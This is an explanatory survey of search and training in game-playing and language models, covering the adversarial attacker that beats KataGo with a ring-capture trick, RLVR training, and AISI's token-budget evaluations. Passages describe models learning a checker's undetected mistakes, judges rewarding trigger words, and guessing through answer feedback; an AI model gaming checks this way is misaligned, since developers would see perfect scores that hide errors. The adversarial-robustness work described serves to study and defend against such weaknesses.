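Wang and colleagues trained a second program, the attacker, to beat KataGo. They used AlphaZero's method, except that the attacker played against a fixed copy of KataGo instead of itself, and its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The attacker had no access to the network's parameters and could make only legal moves. The researchers started it against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it improved.

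The first attacker exploited the scoring rules by leading KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. Training the attacker took 0.13 percent as much compute as training KataGo, and it won 99.9 percent of games when KataGo used no search. The researchers then added a rule that prevented KataGo from passing in such positions, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

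A new attacker, trained against this protected version with about 14 percent of KataGo's training compute, found a deeper weakness. The attacker leads KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones, then surrounds and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99 percent, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

These are the attacker's results against KataGo without the special rule. The attacker itself searched only 600 positions per move.

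| Positions KataGo searched per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

With 4,096 positions per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Searching about 2,400 times as many positions raised its win rate against the attacker from 2.7 to 28 percent. The last two results rest on only 50 games each, so the difference between them could be due to chance, but both are far from safe. Searching ten million positions takes more than an hour per move even on a powerful home computer.

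More search helps slowly because every line of play still ends with an estimate from the same network. If the network misjudges almost all positions that contain a large ring, averaging a million of its estimates repeats the mistake. Search corrects the mistake only when it reaches positions far enough ahead that the danger is obvious. Repeated checks by language models have the same limitation when the checks tend to miss the same errors.

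The attacker plays Go poorly enough that human amateurs beat it, yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. As Jones points out, Elo ratings assume that such circles do not occur, so no single set of Elo ratings could describe all three results.

People can use the weakness too. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, studied the attacker's games and then, without computer help, won more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would almost guarantee a human professional the win. The attacker, without further training, also won 6.1 percent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs, so the weakness is not unique to KataGo.

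### Attempts to repair the weakness

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games (0.08 percent at first) from positions with such rings. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against a new version that searched 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further. It won 47 percent of games when the new version searched 4,096 positions per move and 17.5 percent when it searched 100,000, although the second figure comes from only 40 games.

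Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more thoroughly. They wanted a program that would not lose by making blunders a human would avoid, that would take a lot of compute to attack, and that could overcome its remaining weaknesses with more search.

The first defence was KataGo's own training on ring positions, which had continued for much longer by then. For the second, the researchers ran nine rounds in which they trained KataGo against the latest attacker and then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. The third defence used a different type of network. KataGo's network processes the board through small neighbouring patches, and its developer had suggested that this might make it judge large groups badly. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant parts of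 the board directly. They estimated that it reached the level of top human players when it searched 32,768 positions per move.

| Defence | New attacker's win rate at 65,536 positions per move |
|---|---|
| Training on ring positions (version of May 2024) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 78% |

All three attackers in the table used some form of the ring. The variations look minor to a human and are equally easy for a human to defend against, but training on one did not protect the program from the next. One attacker also found a different trick, in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones and then could not recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. This attacker won 91 percent of games against the December 2023 version when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, but it did less well when KataGo searched more.

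The vision transformer had the same weakness, so the older type of network cannot be its only cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play training. If both players misjudge rings in the same way, neither will try to exploit the mistake, and the results of their games will seldom correct it. AlphaZero's training loop checks the final result of each game exactly, but it learns only from the games it plays.

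The defences had some effect. After the nine rounds, KataGo lost only a few percent of games to attackers it had already played. One newly trained attacker beat it in 81 percent of games at 512 positions per move, but another training run, against more search, stalled at a 4 percent win rate at 4,096 positions. Training the attackers in the arms race took 18 times as much compute as training the defender, so finding attacks with less compute could provide a much wider range of examples. Tseng and colleagues think that enough examples might eventually make a Go program fully robust. But the best attacker against the final version took only 26 percent as much compute to train as that version did.

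### Average strength and worst-case reliability

A program's average strength is its success rate across the opponents it usually meets. If opponent o appears with frequency q(o) and the program beats it with probability w(o), then

average strength = sum of q(o) × w(o)

worst-case reliability = lowest w(o) over all opponents

Suppose one opponent in 10,000 knows the ring attack and always wins with it. The attack would lower KataGo's average win rate by only a hundredth of a percentage point, so ordinary games would hardly reveal it. Go players had used KataGo and studied its play for about three years before Wang and colleagues published the weakness. KataGo's average win rate does not predict its results against an opponent who knows the attack and uses it in every game.

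A match in July 2026 tested something closer to average strength. *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… '인간지능' 희망을 봤다* (권, 2026), a report in the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo, describes how the top-ranked player Shin Jin-seo lost one game to KataGo and then won two. The conditions favoured Shin. According to *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a report on the second game in the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报, Shin started with a two-stone advantage worth about 17 points. KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not compute during Shin's turns, while Shin had five hours plus extra time. Shin used a long opening sequence to reduce the open space on the board and then protected the lead. This is ordinary strong play under a handicap. The match does not show that Shin could beat KataGo on equal terms or whether the latest version still has the ring weakness.

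How much the worst case matters depends on who or what chooses the tasks. A high average may be good enough for proving theorems, because a theorem does not change in response to the program's weaknesses. The worst case matters more for a program that defends a computer network, because attackers look for its mistakes. Over-optimisation against a learned evaluator creates the same problem without a human opponent, because the search itself can find and exploit the evaluator's mistakes.

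## Training on what search finds

Searching with a language model normally leaves the model unchanged. If it needs 100 attempts to fix one kind of software bug today, it will need about 100 for a similar bug tomorrow. Developers can avoid repeating the same search by training the model on the answers that passed the check, much as AlphaZero's network learned from the results of its search. The retrained model may then need only a few attempts, or just one.

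### From accepted answers to a better proposer

The simplest way to do this is *rejection sampling*. The model writes, say, 16 solutions to each of 10,000 problems, the checker discards the ones that fail, and the developers train the model to imitate the rest. The improved model then writes new solutions, including some to problems it had failed to solve, and the cycle repeats. An early example is STaR, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) summarises as keeping the successful explanations and training on them.

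*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) also learns from failures. The model makes a group of attempts at each problem, and the checker gives each attempt a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A common method called GRPO then assigns each attempt the weight

A = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes attempts with a positive weight more likely and attempts with a negative weight less likely. For groups of eight attempts, the formula gives these weights.

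| Right attempts out of 8 | Weight of each right attempt | Weight of each wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

Rare successes and rare failures therefore have a large effect. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, none differs from the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. Learning from hard problems therefore takes many attempts. If the model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, only 8 percent of groups of eight will contain a success, compared with 99 percent of groups of 512.

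### Learning the checker's mistakes

When a wrong answer passes the check, the model learns from it as if it were right. The amount of harm depends on whether the checker's errors are random.

Suppose 10 percent of a model's answers are right, and the checker accepts every right answer and a random 5 percent of the wrong ones. Then 69 percent of the training data is right, by the formula for the accuracy of accepted answers. If the trained model reproduces the accepted answers in the same proportions, its own accuracy rises to 69 percent, and a second round raises it to 98 percent. Each round multiplies the odds of a right answer by t/f, which is 20 here, so the checker's random errors soon matter little.

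Now suppose 10 percent of answers are right, 5 percent contain a mistake that the checker always misses, and the other 85 percent contain mistakes that it catches. After one round of rejection sampling, 67 percent of the answers are right, 33 percent contain the undetected mistake, and the checker accepts all of them. Further rounds change nothing, and a developer who looks only at the checker's results will see a perfect score. Reinforcement learning can even strengthen the mistake more than the right answer if the mistake starts out more common, because the model then produces it more often and receives more rewards for it.

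Training on mathematics often has this problem, because the checker usually compares only the final answer. Flawed reasoning that happens to reach the right number earns the same reward as a sound argument. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, show when training still favours sound reasoning. Let α be the chance that sound reasoning reaches the right answer, β the same chance for flawed reasoning, and s the share of attempts with sound reasoning. With large groups, the average GRPO weight of a sound attempt is proportional to

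(1 − s)(α − β)

This is positive as long as sound reasoning succeeds more often than flawed reasoning. If a flawed shortcut works more often on the training problems, it becomes negative and the model learns the shortcut. Even when it is positive, flawed reasoning can persist for a long time. Wen and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model that, after 180 steps, nearly always gave the right answer to most of the easier training questions. A second model judged that a substantial fraction of the responses still contained flawed reasoning.

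Training is riskier when the checker is weaker. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that reward whichever answer the model gives most often, which would reinforce any error more common than the correct answer. It also cites language-model judges that reward certain trigger words. Some self-training systems write their own problems and need very little human data, but the paper points out that people still have to choose how to judge whether an answer succeeds.

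### How much search does training replace?

*Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023), a report for the research group Epoch AI, made an early general comparison of training and search in language models. It estimated that with most techniques, developers could cut training compute by about a factor of ten by using ten to a hundred times as much inference compute.

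Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*, found a limit to this exchange. On mathematics problems that a smaller model sometimes solved, additional search could let it outperform a model 14 times larger at equal total compute. On the hardest problems, additional search helped very little, as one would expect when p, the chance that a single attempt is right, is close to zero. For those problems, training a larger model was a better use of the compute.

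Rybin estimates that doubling the training compute of the chess engine Stockfish adds about 26 Elo points, while doubling its search compute adds about 110. If those rates held at every scale, the developer should divide total compute between training and search in the ratio 26 to 110. For an engine that will play 1,000 games, training should then use more than 200 times as much compute as the search in any one game.

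More recent experiments show how many attempts a model can save by training on search results. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 competition problems. The table shows the results for GRPO, one of several training methods they compared. The *base model* is the model before this training.

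| Test | Base model, one attempt | Base model, at least one of two right | Trained model, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 64.5% | 76.2% | 77.5% |
| OlympiadBench | 28.5% | 38.5% | 39.6% |
| AIME 2025 | 7.4% | 11.4% | 10.8% |

On these tests, the trained model solved about as many problems in one attempt as the base model did in two. Training required about 1.1 million attempts, so it would save compute overall only after about a million questions, or later if one includes the compute used to update the parameters. But the trained model reaches this accuracy without a checker, which the base model needs to pick the right answer from its two attempts.

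Training saves far more attempts on some other tasks. Nvidia's ProRL training method runs reinforcement learning for unusually long on a mixture of mathematics, code, science, puzzles and instruction following. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) tested a 1.5-billion-parameter ProRL model on hard graph colouring, a puzzle in which linked points must have different colours. The model solved 96 percent of the puzzles in one attempt, while its base model solved 12 percent. The base model would need at least 25 attempts per puzzle, and a checker, to match that.

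Returns diminish as training continues. ProRL's progress levelled off after about 3,000 steps, so in *BroRL*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) continued training from that point in two ways. The table shows average scores on mathematics and code tests.

| Continued training | Time on 64 processors | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 61.69 | 52.00 |
| 16 attempts per problem | 134 hours | 62.02 | 52.74 |
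| 512 attempts per problem | 123 hours | 62.85 | 53.48 |
| 512 attempts per problem | 174 hours | 63.03 | 54.20 |

Searching each problem more thoroughly worked better than training for more steps with small groups of attempts. It also kept the processors busier and produced more groups with both successes and failures. But the longest run used about 20 million attempts to add 1.3 points in mathematics and 2.2 in code. Liu and colleagues did not test group sizes between 16 and 512, so the best size may lie in that range.

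Li and colleagues describe a formula that other researchers have used for such curves:

score = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

Here C is the training compute, R₀ is the starting score, A is the ceiling, M is the compute needed to reach half of the possible gain, and B determines how quickly the score rises. Suppose a model starts at 30 percent with a ceiling of 70 percent, and B is 1. It scores 50 percent when C equals M, 66 percent with ten times as much compute, and 69.6 percent with a hundred times as much. Unlimited training compute would bring it to 70 percent. Li and colleagues suggest that better problems and checkers can raise the ceiling, while changes to the training algorithm mostly affect how fast the model approaches it. They do not treat the formula as a universal law.

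### The case that training only makes existing ability easier to sample

A model that learns only from its own successful attempts may just become more likely to do what it could already do. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by comparing models before and after reinforcement learning. For mathematics, they used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and several Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion, and k, the number of attempts per problem, was at most 128 or 1,024, depending on the test. They also tested models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on programming, and one with 7 billion on problems with images.

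The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts increased. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. A 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of which were among those 23.

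Further training increased the difference. Yue and colleagues trained another model on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 new ones from the same collection.

| Training steps | One attempt | At least one of 256 right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

A program can learn Go from random play, but random text almost never contains a correct solution to a mathematics problem. Language models therefore need training on human text before they can produce any successes, and Yue and colleagues suggest that this training also limits which solutions the models try. Training on solutions from a stronger model, called *distillation*, can get past this limit. In Yue and colleagues' tests, a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning had higher coverage than its base model at every k.

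Wu and colleagues found a similar contrast when they trained one base model on the same dataset in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by imitating example solutions. With one attempt per problem, the reinforcement-trained model solved 40.8 percent of Minerva problems and the imitation-trained model solved 36.0 percent. With 256 attempts, the imitation-trained model solved 66.9 percent, the base model 63.2 percent and the reinforcement-trained model 55.1 percent.

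Another small experiment shows that some apparently new successes were already within reach before training. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 school problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got wrong before training, when it always chose the most likely next token, but solved after training. When the researchers sampled the original model 64 times on each problem, it solved all 29 at least once. On average, 23.5 percent of its samples were correct.

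### Replies to this case

ProRL's developers argued that earlier experiments were too short and covered too few kinds of task for new abilities to appear. Wu and colleagues, some of whom had worked on ProRL, tested this with up to 16,384 attempts per question. Across about 3,400 questions, the second version of the ProRL model solved 48 that its base model did not, but failed on 175 that the base model solved. Even on the hard graph-colouring task, where training had greatly improved single-attempt success, the base and trained models both solved every puzzle within 2,048 attempts.

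On a few tasks, including another graph-colouring task with 20 points, the first ProRL model still had higher coverage than the base model at the largest number of attempts tested. On a leg-counting task, ProRL led by 28 to 4 percent with one attempt, but the base model led by 40 to 30 percent with 1,024.

Chance affects which questions appear in such counts. A model with a 1 in 8,192 chance of solving a question on each attempt will solve it within 8,192 attempts about 63 percent of the time, so if two identical models each made that many attempts, one would solve it and the other would not almost half the time. But chance alone would produce about as many gains as losses, so it is unlikely to explain 175 losses and only 48 gains.

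Wen and colleagues object that coverage also counts right answers that come from wrong reasoning, and that base models often produce these. They counted an attempt as successful only if its answer was right and a language model judged its reasoning sound. By this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model stayed ahead of its base model on AIME 2024 and 2025 at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The two models differed little on two easier tests, whose problems the base model could already solve within a few tries.

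Lucky guesses probably explain part of the base models' advantage, but not all of it. Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the hardest AIME 2024 problems it had solved. For five of the six problems they could judge, they found at least one sound solution. They found the same pattern in programming, where it is very hard to pass a full set of tests by guessing.

Chen and colleagues accept that coverage falls but explain the decline differently. For a problem with success chance p, a small increase in p raises coverage at k attempts in proportion to

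k(1 − p)^(k−1)

With 256 attempts, coverage (the chance that at least one attempt solves the problem) rises 256 times as fast as the single-attempt success rate when that rate is zero. It hardly rises at all when the rate is one in eight, because 256 attempts would almost certainly solve the problem already. Most training updates go to problems that the model has solved at least once in eight attempts. These updates hardly increase coverage, but they make the model's answers less varied, which can stop it from solving other problems. In one run, training from the 5th to the 20th pass through the data raised single-attempt accuracy on two hard tests from 37.3 to 37.7 percent, while coverage at 256 attempts fell from 75.2 to 70.6 percent.

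To test the explanation, Chen and colleagues trained a model only on problems that it had just failed in all eight attempts. They used a version of reinforcement learning that makes failed answers less likely even when every attempt at a problem fails. Coverage at 256 attempts then rose above the base model's on difficult tests. They then developed a method that concentrates training on rarely solved problems. With this method, coverage at 256 attempts was 81.1 percent on Minerva, compared with 80.9 percent for the base model, and both models reached 78.5 percent on OlympiadBench. On AIME 2025, coverage rose from 53.3 to 63.3 percent, but that is only three more problems out of 30. The results suggest that developers can largely avoid the loss of coverage, but they are weak evidence that training increases coverage much.

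Chen and colleagues also found that ordinary training let the model solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times. Some of these successes may be due to luck, since an unchanged model with a 0.1 percent chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 23 percent chance of solving it at least once in another 256 attempts.

### What coverage can and cannot show

Since a language model gives nearly every possible text some probability, the base model could in principle produce almost any solution that a trained model finds. Wu and colleagues note that a useful comparison therefore has to consider which solutions are likely enough to appear within a certain number of attempts. Coverage at k = 1,024 gives almost no information about solutions with a one-in-a-billion chance per attempt, and a decline at that k may not matter to someone who will sample ten answers.

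The distinction between adding ability and making it easier to use also becomes less clear on long tasks. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* argues that training can bring new solutions within reach just by making familiar steps more dependable. Suppose a task has 50 steps and the model gets each one right 80 percent of the time. It completes the task about once in 70,000 attempts, so the task would probably appear unsolvable in a test of 1,024 attempts. If training raises the success rate of each step to 95 percent, the model completes the task about once in 13 attempts, without having learned any new steps.

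Whether the base model or the trained model is the better proposer therefore depends on the search around it. If users can make only a few attempts or have no checker, the trained model is usually better. With a sound checker and thousands of attempts, the base model may solve more problems, because it still produces unusual answers. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends that developers separate three goals that a reward for right answers alone mixes together: preserving rare solutions, making common ones more dependable and discovering new ones.

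### Transfer to new tasks

Training is most valuable if the improvement carries over to problems outside the training data. In the experiment with 2,000 competition problems, 450 training steps raised single-attempt accuracy from 9.9 to 42.5 percent on the training problems and from 10.2 to 28.3 percent on new problems from the same collection. On MATH-500, a separate test, accuracy rose from 34.5 to 76.3 percent. Most of the improvement on the new problems and MATH-500 came in the first 150 steps. After that, accuracy rose by another 16 points on the training problems, but by only 3 on the new ones and 2 on MATH-500.

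Part of the early gain may come from better formatting of answers rather than better mathematics. A checker that looks for the final answer in a particular place rejects a correct solution that puts it elsewhere, so the model earns rewards by learning the format. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* attributes most of the gain from short training to formatting, and finds that longer training adds a modest improvement in reasoning. Learning the format also raises scores on other tests that use it, but it does not help the model with problems it cannot solve.

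Training on mathematics does not always improve performance in other subjects. One method of training on competition mathematics raised the single-attempt accuracy of Chen and colleagues' model from 24.4 to 39.4 percent on Minerva, which contains many physics problems. Wen and colleagues tested a 32-billion-parameter model trained only on mathematics problems with whole-number answers and found no improvement on Minerva. They suggest that Minerva's different subjects and freer answer formats were responsible.

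All these tests have reference answers, so they measure transfer from one checkable task to another. They are weak evidence of whether the same training would improve legal advice or essays. For such tasks, some developers use a language model to judge answers against written criteria, both to train models and to measure the results. Li and colleagues warn that the apparent gains may then reflect the preferences of a particular judge. If the same judge is used for training and testing, a higher score may mean that the advice has improved or only that the model has learned to produce what the judge scores highly. Human experts who had no part in the training could help distinguish the two, but their assessments take much longer and cost much more than running unit tests.

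## Language models tested at larger token budgets

A test of a language model usually sets a token budget, accepts one answer per task and reports one score. A low score may mean only that the model ran out of tokens, so evaluators can give the same model larger and larger budgets and plot its score against the tokens it used. The curve also shows how much more inference compute can raise the score without further training.

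McFadyen and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, drew such curves for seven tests. They ran five of the tests on three of Anthropic's Claude Opus models and three of OpenAI's GPT-5 models. For the other two, on cybersecurity, they reused AISI's earlier results from ten models on one test and five on the other. The 12 different models in the study date from April 2025 to April 2026, and much stronger models have appeared since.

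The token limit for each run ranged from 5 million to 100 million, depending on the test. On the five main tests, when a model's working text grew past 130,000 tokens, the model replaced the older part with a summary and carried on. It could also submit up to 999 answers, but the run ended early if a second model judged that three or more submissions in a row meant the same thing. Each model made ten runs per task and was told whether each submission was right in only five of them.

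On most of the tests, a run scores 0 until the model first submits a right answer and 1 from then on, so the curve is

score(t) = share of runs with at least one right submission within t tokens

This score can't fall as t grows, even if the model later replaces its right answer with a wrong one.

### What the additional tokens bought

The table compares scores at the token budget evaluators usually allow with scores at the study's cap. FrontierMath contains advanced mathematics problems, Humanity's Last Exam has expert questions from many subjects, and Terminal-Bench has command-line tasks. SWE-Bench Pro requires changes to real software, and HealthBench grades medical conversations against criteria that physicians wrote. The last column shows the average gain per tenfold increase in budget.

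| Test | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Cap (tokens) | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| Terminal-Bench | 86 | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

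Scores on Terminal-Bench rose little because the token budget increased by only 37 percent. All six models were still improving at the cap. Scores on SWE-Bench Pro had nearly levelled off at 16 million tokens, but extra tokens helped more at smaller budgets. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of this research, reports that scores on the two software tests rose by about 25 percent between 1 and 10 million tokens.

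The FrontierMath result is the least certain. There are only 12 tasks, each worth 8.3 points, so the average gain is less than one and a half tasks. The reported uncertainty is 11 points. The tasks are also public, so newer models may have been trained on some of them.

HealthBench scores hardly changed with a token budget 625 times larger. AISI suggests that more compute helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code, and helps little where feedback is weak or absent. That fits most of the table, but models gained almost 12 points on Humanity's Last Exam without tools. McFadyen and colleagues list other possible causes of the HealthBench result, including a lack of medical knowledge and limits of the grading.

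The cybersecurity tests showed the most room for growth. One is a set of 71 short hacking exercises, and all ten models that attempted it were still improving at 50 million tokens. Models solved about 8 percent of the exercises only after using more than 10 million tokens. The other test is a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

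In AISI's earlier work on such exercises, each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of points. If a doubling adds 3 points, raising the budget from 1 to 8 million tokens adds 9 points, and adding another 9 requires a budget of 64 million. This smooth curve can arise because tasks differ in length. For each of 289 software and cybersecurity tasks, AISI identified the successful run that used the fewest tokens. The number of tokens in these runs rose roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would need for the task. A larger budget therefore lets models complete somewhat longer tasks, while a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first.

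### Retries with and without feedback

Some of the improvement came from letting models answer more than once. The next table shows how much the score rose between a model's first submission and the end of the run.

| Test | Gain from retries with feedback | Gain without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 25.2 | 9.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16.0 | 12.7 |
| HealthBench | 15.7 | 12.7 |
| Terminal-Bench | 12.4 | 8.4 |
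| FrontierMath | 7.5 | 5.3 |

Feedback made a statistically clear difference only on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro. On the exam, it roughly doubled the models' score, from about 24 to 49.5 percent. McFadyen and colleagues had removed the multiple-choice questions because a model could try each option in turn. But guessing can also work on some short open questions. If a model knows the answer is a whole number between 1 and 10, it can submit each number until one is marked correct. Users seldom have such feedback on expert questions, because someone would already need to know the answer to provide it.

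The gains without feedback also need careful interpretation, because the score counts a run as a success if any submission is right. If the correct answer is 15 and a model submits 12, then 15, then 12 again, the run counts as a success, although the user would probably receive 12. McFadyen and colleagues therefore rescored these runs using only the first or only the last submission. Scores fell on most tests, and fell most on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. Scores on SWE-Bench Pro did not change, because models that reached a right answer kept it.

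Few runs reached the token cap. Without feedback, 98 percent of the runs on Humanity's Last Exam and 94 percent on FrontierMath ended because the model was repeating itself. Raising the cap would not have helped most of these, since the models had run out of new answers. On Terminal-Bench, however, about a third of the runs without feedback reached the cap.

In the study, dividing the full budget among ten separate runs raised the share of tasks with at least one success from 41.7 to 60.6 percent on Humanity's Last Exam and from 50.1 to 78.4 percent on HealthBench. The gains were only 3 percentage points on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro and 6 on Terminal-Bench, where a run needs many tokens before it makes progress. Ten short runs overtook one long run at a total of about 219,000 tokens on Humanity's Last Exam, but only above 23 million on SWE-Bench Pro. These figures count a task as solved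 if any run succeeds, so a user who has no way to check the answers would benefit less from the additional runs.

### Newer models make better use of large budgets

McFadyen and colleagues checked whether newer model generations solved more tasks, solved the same tasks more often, or solved them with fewer tokens. They counted a task as within a model's reach if the model solved it in at least two runs, so a single lucky success didn't count.

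Newer models could solve more tasks on all six tests in this analysis, and on most tests the gains were larger for harder tasks. They also succeeded more often on the tasks they could solve, except on HealthBench, but used fewer tokens on only four of the six tests. Despite the average gains, AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30 percent of tasks, depending on the test.

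The measured pace of progress depends on the token budget. AISI estimates the length of the cybersecurity tasks that a model can complete 80 percent of the time, measured by how long they take a human. For the strongest models in its analysis, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased this length from about 2 hours to about 14 hours. The trend over the past year was also about 60 percent steeper at the larger budget, because newer models gained more from the additional tokens.

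Newer models gained less from parallel runs. On FrontierMath, three of the newest models did slightly better with one long run than with ten short ones. A system that samples many short answers would therefore benefit less from each new generation of models than one that lets the model work longer.

### Whether there is a ceiling

In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a 2026 talk at a machine-learning conference, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown argues that a single score hides both what a model can do and how dangerous it might be. In *A Single Number Doesn’t Make Sense Anymore*, an interview from The Transcript Desk, he accepts the suggestion that people can buy arbitrary amounts of intelligence with inference compute, and adds that "you should spend infinite money on your eval". No evaluator can do that, so on this view the highest score a model could reach stays unknown. In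 the interview's example, a developer tests a model with $10 of computation per task, while a user could easily spend $1,000.

Brown does not think compute can replace training. The interviewer, François Chaubard, describes a model that has seen only bubble sort, a slow sorting method, and doubts that any amount of thinking would lead it to the much faster merge sort. Brown agrees that it probably would not, and says this is why models need varied training data. If a model does write merge sort, the speedup is easy to notice. Better prior knowledge makes the model more likely to write it, so it finds the useful idea sooner.

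*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) provides some evidence that scores stop rising as token budgets grow. It collects published scores and token counts for many models. In every half-year of releases, the best models' average score levelled off beyond some number of tokens, and the runs with the most tokens usually did not have the highest scores. The budget at which scores peaked mostly grew over time. The post comes from a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, but the post does not necessarily represent MIRI's views.

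Models trained with more compute needed fewer tokens to reach the same score. On a test of graduate-level science questions, models with about a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million tokens to match a score that the larger models reached with 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla describes this difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or 25 times as many tokens, but the ratio of the two figures is about 14. The gain from each additional token also varied. On a test of scientific programming, the larger of two OpenAI models gained about five times as much per token as the smaller one, but on a test of customer-service conversations the smaller one gained more.

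This evidence does not refute Brown. Each point on these curves comes from whichever models happened to use that many tokens, so a fall at the highest token counts may mean only that weaker models wrote more. Scores must also level off on a test where the best models are already close to 100 percent. Most of the data come from questions with short answers, whereas AISI's cybersecurity curves kept rising. A model can reach its ceiling on a particular test with a small token budget, as on HealthBench. For long tasks with good feedback, the available measurements give only a lower bound on what models can achieve.

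### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

The formula for repeated attempts and AISI's scoring method both assume that further tries never make the result worse. But a model that reasons for longer before giving one answer can do worse. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) designed tasks to elicit this effect in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*.

Each question in one set describes someone who has an apple and an orange, includes as many as five irrelevant statements about probabilities, and asks how many fruits there are. The answer is always two. Claude Opus 4 was right nearly every time with little or no reasoning, but only 85 to 90 percent of the time with long reasoning. When the distractions were pieces of Python code, its accuracy fell to about 80 percent. In their written reasoning, models tried to use every detail in the question, considered the simple answer, and then returned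 to the distractions. OpenAI's o3 was more stable, and its accuracy on the Python version rose when the researchers asked for more reasoning.

The researchers varied the length of reasoning in two ways. In one, they set the amount of reasoning. In the other, they left it unset, took five answers to each question and compared the shortest with the longest. The accuracy of DeepSeek's R1 on the fruit questions with five distractions fell from 70 to 30 percent, but only when the amount was unset. That comparison can't show that length caused the errors, because a model may write more when it is already having trouble with a question. The fall in Claude's accuracy is better evidence, since it also appeared when the researchers set the amount of reasoning.

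On another task, predicting students' grades from facts about their lives, longer reasoning led some models to rely on plausible but irrelevant facts. Giving the models a few worked examples largely corrected this. Gema and colleagues found no such decline on standard arithmetic tests, so the effect depends on the task.

Later work measured it on ordinary benchmarks by interrupting models at intermediate points and asking for an answer. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* reports that the accuracy of six models ended between 5.6 and 13.4 points below its peak.<br>

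In this 2026 paper, between 41 and 74 percent of the reasoning came after the peak, and most of the late steps changed nothing. Choosing the peak of a noisy curve in hindsight somewhat exaggerates the fall that follows. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) also links long reasoning to models abandoning correct answers. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) distinguishes this harmful reasoning from merely wasteful reasoning, because cutting the wasteful kind saves money but doesn't improve any answers.

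A system with a large budget but no sound checker therefore needs some rule for when to stop thinking.

### Comparing models at equal spending

Since scores depend on the budget, a fair comparison has to spend the same amount on each model, and which model scores higher may depend on that amount. Suppose model A scores 50 percent with $1 per task and 55 percent with $100, while model B scores 40 percent with $1 and 80 percent with $100. Model A is better at the smaller budget and model B at the larger one. Testing at a single budget is enough only if both models' scores have levelled off by that point.

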